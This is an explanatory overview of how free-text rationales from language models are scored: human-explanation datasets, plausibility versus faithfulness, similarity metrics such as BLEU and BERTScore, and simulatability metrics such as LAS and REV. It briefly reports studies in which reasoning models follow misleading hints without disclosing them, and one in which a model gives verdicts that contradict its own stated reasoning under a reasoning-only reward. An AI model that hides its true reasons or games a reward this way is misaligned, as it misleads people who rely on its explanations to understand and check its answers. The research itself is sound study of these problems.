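# How the quality of free-text rationales is evaluated, and why no automated metric has become standard

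## What a free-text rationale is and what a score for one would have to measure

A free-text rationale is an explanation, in ordinary unrestricted sentences, of why an answer is right or why a model gave it. Natural language processing researchers also call it a free-text or natural language explanation, and most use "rationale" and "explanation" interchangeably. People write rationales for datasets, and language models produce them alongside their own answers or for answers they are given. Several automatic metrics score the quality of rationales, but none is standard. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks and applications. Researchers therefore often ask people which of two rationales is better, or whether one is acceptable, but this method also has problems.

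The main alternative to a free-text rationale is a highlight, a selection of words or sentences from the input that support the answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives an example with both kinds. In one sentence a race dog runs on a track, in another it runs around its yard, and the correct label is contradiction. A highlight can mark words such as "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. This fact makes the two words conflict, and it is not in the input. Some answers have no usable highlight. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence in which a city government refuses protesters a permit because "they feared violence". "They" refers to the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, and no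 part of the sentence states that reason.

Highlights are easier to score, though, because a program can count how many of the marked words a person also marked. Free text has no such fixed units, and fluent sentences can fail in different ways. For example, one multiple-choice question asks what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its shape. The correct answer is "full of air", and the other options are "punctured", "popular in america", "gone" and "round".

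| Kind | Rationale | What it offers the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it. | A general fact that settles the question |
| Vacuous | A basketball with a hole in it that kept its shape would not be full of air. | The question and answer joined into a statement |
| Leaking | "Full of air" is obviously the one to pick. | The answer, with no reason for it |
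| False | Basketballs are solid rubber, so there is never any air inside. | A reason that would work if it were true |

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) quotes the good rationale, which is a real dataset entry; the other three were invented for contrast. The faults overlap, since a vacuous rationale also gives the answer away. All four texts are grammatical and point to the correct option, so checking for fluency or for whether a reader can recover the answer would not separate them.

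### The datasets

Most of the experiments on scoring draw on a few collections of human explanations. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" is labelled a contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Workers highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

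*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, or Common Sense Explanations, a dataset of explanations for CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each question, a single crowdworker saw the options and the correct answer, and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. Automatic checks required only that the worker highlight some words, write an explanation of at least four words, and not simply copy the question or an option. The later version, 1.11, has five options per question and 10,962 explanations.

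In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) had annotators write new explanations for the same 10,962 questions, creating the ECQA dataset. Each ECQA rationale has to explain why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong. When asked where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the CoS-E worker wrote "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA rationale describes a frisbee as a plastic disc made for skimming through the air, then adds that it may be outside or in a park at any time, and that the remaining options apply only after play. ECQA rationales average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E.

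*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. To answer the title question, a reader has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Annotators recorded the facts and steps for each question. Wiegreffe and Marasović class these annotations as structured explanations, not free text, but later work uses the facts as reference rationales, which are human-written texts that other rationales are compared against.

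### Human rationales are not a safe standard

Scoring a new rationale by comparing it with a stored human one works only if the human one is good, and in CoS-E it often isn't. Narang and colleagues found a question about what little Sarah thought boys had, with the answer "cooties", for which the recorded explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the phrase "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is the explanation for 529 items, nearly 5% of the dataset, and is probably the work of one annotator. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy after their checks, but the data was good enough for training a model, which was their aim.

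Isolated howlers could be rare. Sun and colleagues measured the ordinary case by asking whether a rationale adds background knowledge that helps someone answer. Three crowdworkers compared the CoS-E and ECQA rationales for each of 120 questions, and by majority vote 85.8% of the ECQA rationales added background, against 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. One of the authors then sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E development set by hand and found that 88.45% added none. About half of those revealed the answer and did nothing else. The rest did not manage even that: one reads "This word is most relevant". (These are the counts in the paper's tables. The headline percentages in its abstract and introduction differ from them and from each other.)

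The same researchers also wrote deliberately vacuous rationales for 100 questions and asked workers which text they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background. When the choice was between a vacuous rationale and one from CoS-E, workers chose neither 92% of the time, the vacuous one 5% and the CoS-E one 3%. When the alternative came from ECQA instead, they chose it 73% of the time and the vacuous one 9%. ECQA is therefore a much better reference than CoS-E, although workers still chose neither text in 14% of cases.

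ECQA's rationales all discuss the correct option first. No reader would mind this, but it is a flaw because sentence order alone gives a clue to the answer. Sun and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, with unshuffled ECQA rationales attached to 5% of the training questions. It answered 93.9% of test questions correctly when the rationales were in their original order and 76.7% when their sentences were shuffled.

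The e-SNLI explanations are cleaner but still contain errors. Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment pairs, where workers tended to give only part of the reason or repeat the sentence. The researchers had already sent 11% of the whole dataset back for rewriting because those explanations followed uninformative templates.

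### Plausibility, faithfulness and human utility

Even with perfect references, it would be unclear which property a score should measure, because "good" has at least three meanings here. Plausibility is how convincing people find a rationale as support for the answer. Faithfulness is whether the rationale reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Human utility is whether it helps a person answer correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes many researchers for confusing plausibility with faithfulness. It warns that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

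A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that a professor favoured a certain answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. These models write out working before the answer text that the user sees. In more than half of the cases the answer text did not acknowledge the hint, and in 11.8% neither the answer text nor the working did. A reader could find such an answer convincing without learning why the model gave it.

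A rationale can be useful without being plausible or faithful. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, count a rationale as useful when people who first got a question wrong get it right after reading the rationale. One rationale they count as useful addresses whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dates the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, and anyone who knows the period would find the rationale implausible, but it leads to the correct answer, yes. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the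 highlights would have no connection with the model's reasoning.

They also conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Annotators' votes and ratings therefore measure plausibility, or something near it, however the question is worded. In some experiments the question of faithfulness does not arise, because the model is explaining an answer that somebody else chose. For example, in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 the gold label, the answer that the dataset records as correct, and had it write a rationale for that answer.

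Sun describes all automatic tests of faithfulness as proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. Scores can also differ substantially between tests. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of hints like Young's, overall faithfulness was 69.7% when measured by a language-model judge and 82.6% when measured by a pipeline built partly on text patterns.

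### Four obstacles to a standard metric

The same answer can have many correct rationales. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark by Kayser and colleagues for explanations of answers about images, includes the question "Is the girl happy?", whose answer is yes. One correct explanation is that she is smiling broadly and another is that her team has just scored, yet the two have almost nothing in common. Human explanations also vary widely in the e-SNLI test set. Camburu and colleagues compared the third explanation of each sentence pair with the other two using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, and got 22.51. The same rationale can also be correct for opposite labels. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails that a person is there, and also why it contradicts the claim that no person is there. Similarity to a stored rationale therefore correlates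 only weakly with human ratings of quality.

Quality also has several dimensions, which can conflict. Aggarwal and colleagues ask that an explanation be comprehensive, refute the wrong options, contain nothing redundant, and read coherently. But a reader who needed only the main reason may find the sentences refuting other options redundant. Wiegreffe and colleagues had annotators rate grammar, factual accuracy, generality, new information, support for the label and amount of information, as well as overall acceptability. A single score has to weigh such qualities against each other. There is no agreed answer to how much new information makes up for one factual error, for example, and it is doubtful that one answer would suit every task.

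Part of the reason is that people use explanations for different things. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, lists learning from an explanation, checking that the explainer understands, teaching, assigning blame, and persuading. A developer looking for a bug needs faithfulness and can put up with clumsy prose, while a student needs true background facts and may not care how the model reached its answer. Whether a rationale should reveal the answer also depends on its use. Sun and colleagues say that doing so does not make a rationale less useful to a human reader, since an explanation naturally leads to its answer, but does make it bad training material. On the CoS-E questions whose rationales leaked the answer and added no background, T5's accuracy rose from 46.8% without rationales to 89.0% with rationales at test time and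 for only 5% of the training questions, mostly through copying. On the 59 questions whose rationales added background without leaking the answer, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 59.9%. A score based on how much a rationale helps a model would therefore favour rationales that only leak the answer, unless it corrected for leakage.

To check a metric, researchers typically have people rate a set of rationales, score the same set with the metric, and compute a rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orderings match. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no monotone relation and -1 for exact reversal. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a metric orders five rationales as people do except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and the coefficient is 0.9. The calculation treats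 the human ordering as correct, but people disagree, so noise in their ratings limits how well even an excellent metric can score.

Researchers estimate the noise in annotators' judgments by reporting agreement corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected if the annotators' labels were shuffled at random, then subtracts the result from 1. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. Wiegreffe and colleagues report alphas between 0.2 and 0.5 when annotators chose the better of two explanations. Sun and colleagues report 0.43 on a related coefficient, Fleiss's kappa, for the background-knowledge question.

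Alpha needs careful interpretation. If two annotators each choose A or B on ten items and agree on eight, the observed disagreement is 0.2.

- If the eight agreed items split four and four, the twenty labels include ten As and ten Bs. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 10/19, or about 0.53, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, about 0.62.
- If all eight agreed items are A, the pool has eighteen As and two Bs. Two random labels now differ with probability of only about 0.19, and alpha is about -0.06.

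The annotators agree equally often in both cases, but in the lopsided one alpha is slightly below chance level even though both people clearly favour A. Aggarwal and colleagues met this problem when three judges compared ECQA with CoS-E. The judges thought ECQA better overall in 92.3% of comparisons and CoS-E better in 0.3%. The researchers left out Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected coefficient, because it can be low and misleading when one choice dominates. A low alpha is therefore hard to interpret without the raw percentages.

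Judgements of a rationale also depend on what it is compared with, and an agreement coefficient from a single study would not show this. Sun and colleagues ran two studies using the same 120 questions and the same human rationales. One compared CoS-E with ECQA, and the other compared each dataset with rationales generated by T5. Summed across their categories, the share of CoS-E rationales judged to provide background was 30.0% in the comparison with ECQA and 45.8% in the comparison with T5. ECQA's share fell from 85.8% in the comparison with CoS-E to 62.6% in the comparison with T5.

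## Scoring by similarity to a human-written rationale

Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, so researchers often score rationales automatically. The most common method measures how closely a new rationale, called the candidate, resembles a reference rationale from a dataset. The measures come from machine translation and summarization, where a text that closely resembles a good human version is usually good too. Resemblance is weaker evidence of quality for rationales, because correct ones can differ widely.

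### Counting shared words

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR score a candidate by the words it shares with the reference. BLEU and ROUGE count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It computes this share separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference. BLEU-1 uses only single words, and BLEU-4 uses all four lengths.

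The basic form of ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains, though many papers combine recall with precision. ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. METEOR matches single words and also counts other forms of a word, synonyms and paraphrases as matches. It lowers the score when the matches are scattered.

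For the happy girl in *e-ViL*, the reference could be "Because she has a big smile on her face" and the candidate "Because her team just scored a goal". Three of the candidate's seven words also occur in the reference ("because", "her" and "a"), but none of its word pairs do. BLEU-1 is therefore 3/7 times a penalty of about 0.75 for being two words shorter than the reference, and BLEU-4 is zero.

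A second candidate copies the reference but replaces "a" with "no". It keeps eight of the nine words, six of the eight pairs, four of the seven triples and two of the six four-word runs, so its BLEU-4 is about 0.60.

| Candidate | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because her team just scored a goal | 0.32 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Because she has no big smile on her face | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

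(The ROUGE figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.) The second candidate is a reason to think the girl is unhappy, yet it scores far higher on every measure.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give a similar example from ordinary paraphrase. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper also notes that BLEU only mildly penalizes swapping a cause and its effect, since "A because B" and "B because A" share almost all their short n-grams when A and B are long phrases. Such a swap can invalidate a whole explanation, whereas in a translation it would be one error among many.

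### Comparing meanings

Zhang and colleagues' BERTScore measures degrees of similarity between words instead of counting exact matches. It uses BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then computes the cosine similarity between every word in the candidate and every word in the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. BERTScore pairs each reference word with its closest match in the candidate, and the average similarity of these pairs is the recall, R. Pairing each candidate word with its closest match in the reference and averaging gives the precision, P. The final score is 2PR/(P + R).

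Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline b, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.80, raw scores of 0.82 and 0.84 would become 0.10 and 0.20. Rescaling does not change the ranking of the candidates.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, instead trained BERT to predict human ratings directly. Rated text is scarce, so they first made about 6.5 million practice pairs, each matching a Wikipedia sentence with an altered version. To alter the sentences, they had BERT fill in blanked-out words, translated sentences into another language and back, and deleted words at random. The model learned to predict several properties of each pair, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one sentence entails or contradicts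 the other. They then trained it on human ratings, mainly of translations.

Scoring by similarity to a human-written reference worked well for translation. On 2017 data from an annual competition for translation metrics, BLEURT's Pearson correlation with human ratings averaged 0.818 over seven source languages, compared with 0.475 for BLEU. A reference translation states the one meaning that a translation has to preserve, but a reference rationale states only one of the possible reasons. BERTScore and BLEURT compare the two texts without seeing the question, the answer or the image, so they cannot detect a good reason that the reference leaves out.

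### The e-ViL ratings

In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues compared ten similarity metrics with human ratings of explanations from four models on three image datasets. VQA-X has fairly simple questions. e-SNLI-VE is a version of e-SNLI with a picture in place of the first sentence of each pair. VCR has questions about scenes from films, and the answers often depend on guesses about what people feel or intend.

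Annotators first answered the question themselves, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The annotators then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. The researchers averaged three annotators' ratings for each explanation, so two yeses and a weak no gave 0.78. Each annotator also rated the dataset's own explanation for the same item without knowing which was which. This gave every model the same point of comparison.

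For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 300 items that the model had answered correctly, for a total of 3,600 explanations. They excluded 34 because all three annotators had answered the question wrongly, which left 3,566.

A model's overall score is its task score multiplied by its average explanation score. On VQA-X, the researchers' own model, e-UG, had a task score of 80.5% and an explanation score of 71.5 out of 100, for an overall score of 57.6. This method counts every explanation of a wrong answer as zero. A model therefore can't rank high by explaining a few easy answers well, but two models with the same overall score can differ a lot in how well they explain. The datasets' own explanations scored 84.5 on VQA-X, 76.2 on e-SNLI-VE and 77.3 on VCR.

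The rank correlations between the metrics and these ratings were low, and they varied widely between datasets:

| Metric | All three datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.222 | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.032 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
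| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

If the scores and ratings were roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen explanations would be the one people preferred about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.293, and about 65% of the time at 0.438. For BLEU on VCR, the figure would be about 51%, hardly better than chance.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that the metrics do worst on VCR because its explanations are more complex or more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. One VCR question asks what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine. The answer is that the recipient would drink until he was drunk, and the reference explanation is that he is sad and sad people tend to drink too much. Saying that he has a whole bottle to himself might be just as acceptable, but would have almost nothing in common with the reference.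 On VQA-X, the answer often determines the explanation. If the answer is that a woman is surfing, the explanation is that she is riding a wave on a surfboard, which someone could write without seeing the picture.

Flawed references are a less likely cause of the gap. Annotators gave a yes or weak yes to VCR's own explanations 87.9% of the time and to e-SNLI-VE's 82.8%, yet the correlations are lower on VCR. Noise in the ratings probably lowers all the correlations, since each explanation had at most three raters. It might lower them more on VCR, where the questions are harder to judge.

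BERTScore and BLEURT, which compare meanings, did somewhat better than BLEU and ROUGE-L on the two harder datasets. But on VQA-X, BLEURT had the lowest correlation of all ten metrics.

### Tests on other kinds of explanation

BLEURT did better in Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie's *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (2021). They collected the ExBAN corpus, in which 85 people explained three diagrams of Bayesian networks in their own words. The arrows in such a diagram show which events affect the probability of others; in one of the three, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, and those with top marks on both became the references.

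BLEURT correlated with informativeness at 0.39 and with clarity at 0.34, BERTScore at 0.37 and 0.33, and BLEU-4 at 0.13 and 0.10. For example, in the third diagram, the harvest and a subsidy affect a product's cost. Raters gave 7 for both qualities to an explanation that the harvest and subsidies dictate the cost, which then decides whether anyone buys the product. They gave 2 and 1.5 to "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??". The bad explanation had the higher BLEU-1, 0.28 against 0.18, and both had a BERTScore of 0.20. Only BLEURT clearly scored the good explanation higher, at 0.51 against 0.30.

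However, the study is a fairly easy test, because people wrote all the explanations and the arrows in a diagram largely determine what a good one must mention. Clinciu and colleagues also removed explanations whose raters were almost evenly split between good and bad marks, which would be the hardest for a metric to score. BLEU-2 reached 0.33 for informativeness, not far behind BLEURT. METEOR, nearly the best metric in *e-ViL*, was the worst here, at 0.09. A metric that does well on one kind of explanation may therefore do badly on another.

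BLEURT also correlated best with human ratings in *Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), which had language models explain what makes a tweet hateful when the hatred is only implied. Across 68 explanations, BLEURT correlated at 0.50 with informativeness and 0.41 with clarity, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for BERTScore and 0.31 and 0.15 for BLEU-1. This study too had dropped contested items, 32 out of 100. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha for the three research assistants who rated the explanations was only 0.35, and a first attempt with crowdworkers had produced 0.14.

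Some of the agreement between metrics and human judgments may come from how well a text is written. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on explanations for ECQA questions. Both metrics agreed well with the votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with the votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores. Joshi and colleagues found that BERTScore also fails to track whether a rationale helps people answer correctly.

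### The case for similarity scores

Researchers keep using these metrics for practical reasons. Sellam and colleagues point out that crowdsourced evaluation is too slow and expensive for daily work on a model, whereas an automatic metric costs almost nothing. Kayser and colleagues had just shown how weak the metrics were, but still used them to choose their models' training settings because paying people to rate the rationales from every setting would have been too expensive. They combined BERTScore with four word-based metrics using harmonic means, which pull the result towards the lowest score, so a high score on one metric was not enough for a setting to be chosen.

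Similarity scores are also repeatable, in that the same program always gives the same text the same score, though different programs may give it different scores. Narang and colleagues reported a BLEU of 33.7 for the e-SNLI explanations of their model WT5-11B, using a standardized version called SacreBLEU. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) calculated a BLEU of 29.01 for the model's e-SNLI explanations, a difference larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

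A metric can be unreliable for single texts and still rank whole systems correctly, because random errors cancel out over many texts. In translation, for example, BLEU scores correlated only weakly with human judgments of individual sentences on German-to-English data from 2018, with a Kendall's tau (a rank coefficient) of 0.316. But BLEU's average scores for 16 translation systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.971 with the human scores. If the same were true of explanations, the low correlations in *e-ViL* would matter little to a researcher who only wanted to know which model explains better.

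Encouraged by the results of Clinciu and colleagues, Schuff and colleagues tested whether BLEURT could replace a user study. They took seven models that label e-SNLI sentence pairs and explain their labels. For 100 pairs, five crowdworkers judged whether each model's label and explanation were correct, whether the explanation was grammatical and whether it included the necessary common sense. The models' scores differed by up to 10.17 points in BLEU and 0.31 in BLEURT, but the highest- and lowest-scoring models on each metric did not differ significantly in the crowdworkers' answers to any of the four questions.

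The scores may still be informative despite the study's results. A difference that is not significant may still exist, and yes-or-no answers can miss differences between two acceptable explanations. In the two comparisons where workers found one model's explanations significantly more correct, that model also had a BLEU about seven points higher. But WT5-11B, which had the highest BLEU and BLEURT, did not significantly outperform any other model. The e-SNLI references did no better than the models and ranked in the lower half on all four questions, so making explanations more similar to them is unlikely to please readers.

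One item shows how a model's rationale can differ from the reference without being worse. In the first sentence a man plays the accordion while happy people pass, and in the second he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. The reference mentions both conflicts, but either is enough to justify the label. WT5-11B generated only the first, that the man could not play the accordion and mime at the same time, and another model generated only the second: "Happy people are not angry people."

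In a more recent comparison, human ratings and similarity scores were highest for different models. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) built a system that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts and explains its predictions, and ran it with four language models. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations per model from 1 to 5 for clarity, how well they linked the facts to the outcome, and usefulness. GPT-4o mini came first on all three, with 4.57, 4.96 and 4.37. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 3.44, 3.29 and 3.33, but it had the highest ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR on both datasets that supplied the references. On the larger dataset, its BLEU was 7.06, compared with 3.24 for GPT-4o mini.

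On both datasets, BERTScore placed GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B above Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the advocates divided the models in the same way. This agreement is only slight evidence for the metric, since a random ordering of four models would put the right two on top one time in six. All the scores lie between 81.5 and 82.9, but raw BERTScores always fall in a narrow range, so their closeness doesn't show that the models tied.

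Averaging cannot correct an error that shifts the scores of all a model's explanations in the same direction. The evaluation in *Vichara* is prone to such errors because its explanations have five fixed sections, from the facts of the case to the predicted conclusion, while the references are in a different format. A model could get a higher BLEU score because it happens to write more like the references, whatever the quality of its legal reasoning. Nair and Anish expected this problem and reported the automatic scores only for completeness.

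Similarity scores are therefore most defensible for comparing versions of one model that write in the same style, on a task where few different explanations fit the answer. They are poor evidence that one good model explains better than another, but they can detect a severe drop in quality. In the ExBAN examples, every metric gave low scores to a string of words and equals signs that raters had marked 1 out of 7.

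### Matching reasons instead of words

In 2026 researchers still report the older metrics, and often also use a language model to check something those metrics can't measure. For example, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) scores generated text with BLEU and BLEURT, and uses a language model to check whether a generated conclusion contradicts its premises.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, keep the idea of comparing a text with a human reference but change the unit of comparison from words to reasons. Their benchmark concerns models that choose the better of two responses to a request, so the rationales justify a preference and not an answer to a question. The method has four steps:

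1. GPT-5 splits an expert's written justification into separate points that cite specific evidence, and drops vague remarks and repetitions. The researchers keep items with three to seven points.
2. The model under test chooses a response and lists five reasons.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1. A reason that is missing, contradicted or too general scores 0.
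4. A program finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and divides that total by the number of human points.

The one-to-one rule stops a model from matching several human points with one broad reason. In one item, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred the second response and made four points: the first response left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, but o3 found three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini praised the emoji and clear labels and scored 0.

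The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. The measure also helped in training. A model rewarded only for choosing the right response averaged 80.3% on two benchmarks of judging ability. When the researchers multiplied that reward by a score for matching the human reasons, the average rose to 84.6%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that conflicted with its own reasoning.

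This method still needs people to write the reasons, which limits how much labour it saves. Using two different language models to match the reasons produced scores that agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983), but this does not show that people would have matched them the same way.

Matching by reasons would fix one of the two errors that word counts make in the example of the happy girl. "Because she has no big smile on her face" would correctly score 0, since it contradicts the human reason. But "Because her team just scored a goal" would also score 0, even though it could explain her happiness, because the person who wrote the reference mentioned her smile instead.

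## Scoring by how far a rationale helps a model predict the answer

Researchers can also score a rationale by measuring how much it helps someone predict the answer, which doesn't require a human-written rationale for comparison. For example, someone told that a girl's team just scored a goal will probably guess that she is happy.

These scores are based on simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's output. The observer, called the simulator, can be a person or a second model. The rationale's contribution is the simulator's accuracy with the question and the rationale, minus its accuracy with the question alone. If a simulator predicts 70 of 100 answers from the questions alone and 82 when it also has the rationales, the gain is 12 percentage points.

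### Rationale Quality and LAS

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) used a variant in which the second model predicts the gold label instead of the first model's answer. Later papers call this variant Rationale Quality, or RQ. Wiegreffe et al. trained one T5 model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question plus a human rationale. Human rationales raised accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI and by 19.1 points on version 1.11 of CoS-E. Rationales from a T5 model that produced its answer and rationale together lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on e-SNLI and by 6.1 points on CoS-E.

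A negative score may mean that the rationale is poor, or that it is a good argument for a wrong answer the first model chose. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that their metric cannot separate the two. In their small check against human judgement, one of them scored 60 items from each of the two datasets and agreed with the metric 82.5% of the time.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had the simulator predict the model's own answer, so a rationale gets credit for supporting that answer well even when the answer is wrong. Their main concern was label leakage, in which a rationale gives away the answer. They estimated that about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, but they wanted to measure what a rationale contributes apart from it.

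Their metric, LAS, first tests whether the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone. If it can, the rationale counts as leaking. LAS then averages the gain within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, and the score is the mean of those two averages. Suppose 80 rationales leak and have an average gain of 0.30, while 20 do not leak and have an average gain of -0.10. The average over all 100 is 0.22, but LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so the score is 0.10.

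Each of the 20 rationales in the smaller group therefore counts four times as much as one in the larger group. If 97% of e-SNLI rationales leak, about 300 of the 9,824 test items determine half the score. LAS stops leaking rationales from dominating the average, but it does not remove or penalize them. If every rationale in a set leaks, LAS is undefined because one of the two groups is empty.

Three of the researchers did the T5 simulator's task themselves on 600 items to test whether it is a fair substitute for a person. The rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for which rationales leaked the answer and 0.29 for how much the rationale helped on individual items. In 159 cases, T5 predicted the answer correctly only when it had the rationale. The same was true of the human simulators in only 50 of those cases, and often they could already predict the answer from the question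 alone.

Crowdworkers also rated rationales from 1 to 5 on how well they explained the chosen answer. LAS did not track these ratings. On the CommonsenseQA questions, leaking rationales that turned a wrong prediction into a right one averaged 2.58, and those that made no difference averaged 2.65. On both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the rationale alone. The instructions told workers to give low ratings to rationales that merely repeated the answer, so workers were probably not rewarding bare restatements. More likely, clear explanations also make the answer easy to recover. If so, correcting for leakage removes part of what people like.

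Researchers disagree about what the ideal rationale would be for a metric of this kind. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, set three requirements:

- The model's predicted label, used as its own rationale, should score higher than any other text.
- The score should change when someone alters the meaning of the rationale, and stay the same under a paraphrase.
- The score should not depend on how accurate the first model is.

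No existing simulatability metric met all three requirements on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's pretraining. A pretrained simulator can answer many questions without the rationale, so its accuracy partly reflects its own knowledge. Simulators without pretraining did better on the first and third requirements, by 42% and 43% on average. But the first requirement makes sense only for measuring consistency between rationale and label, because it gives the top score to a "rationale" that merely states the answer.

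### REV: information beyond a restatement

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much more a rationale helps a model predict the label than a vacuous rationale does, so a vacuous rationale is meant to score zero.

The mathematics comes from information theory. The mutual information between a rationale and a label is the amount by which knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. Calculating it requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows, and it assumes an observer with unlimited ability to extract information from text. V-information replaces this observer with a chosen family of models, V, such as all the versions of T5 that training could produce. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after reading a text B is

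H(Y | B) = the lowest average of -log f(y | b) that any model f in V can achieve,

where f(y | b) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If B is the vacuous rationale and R is the real one, the information that R adds is

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) - H(Y | R, B).

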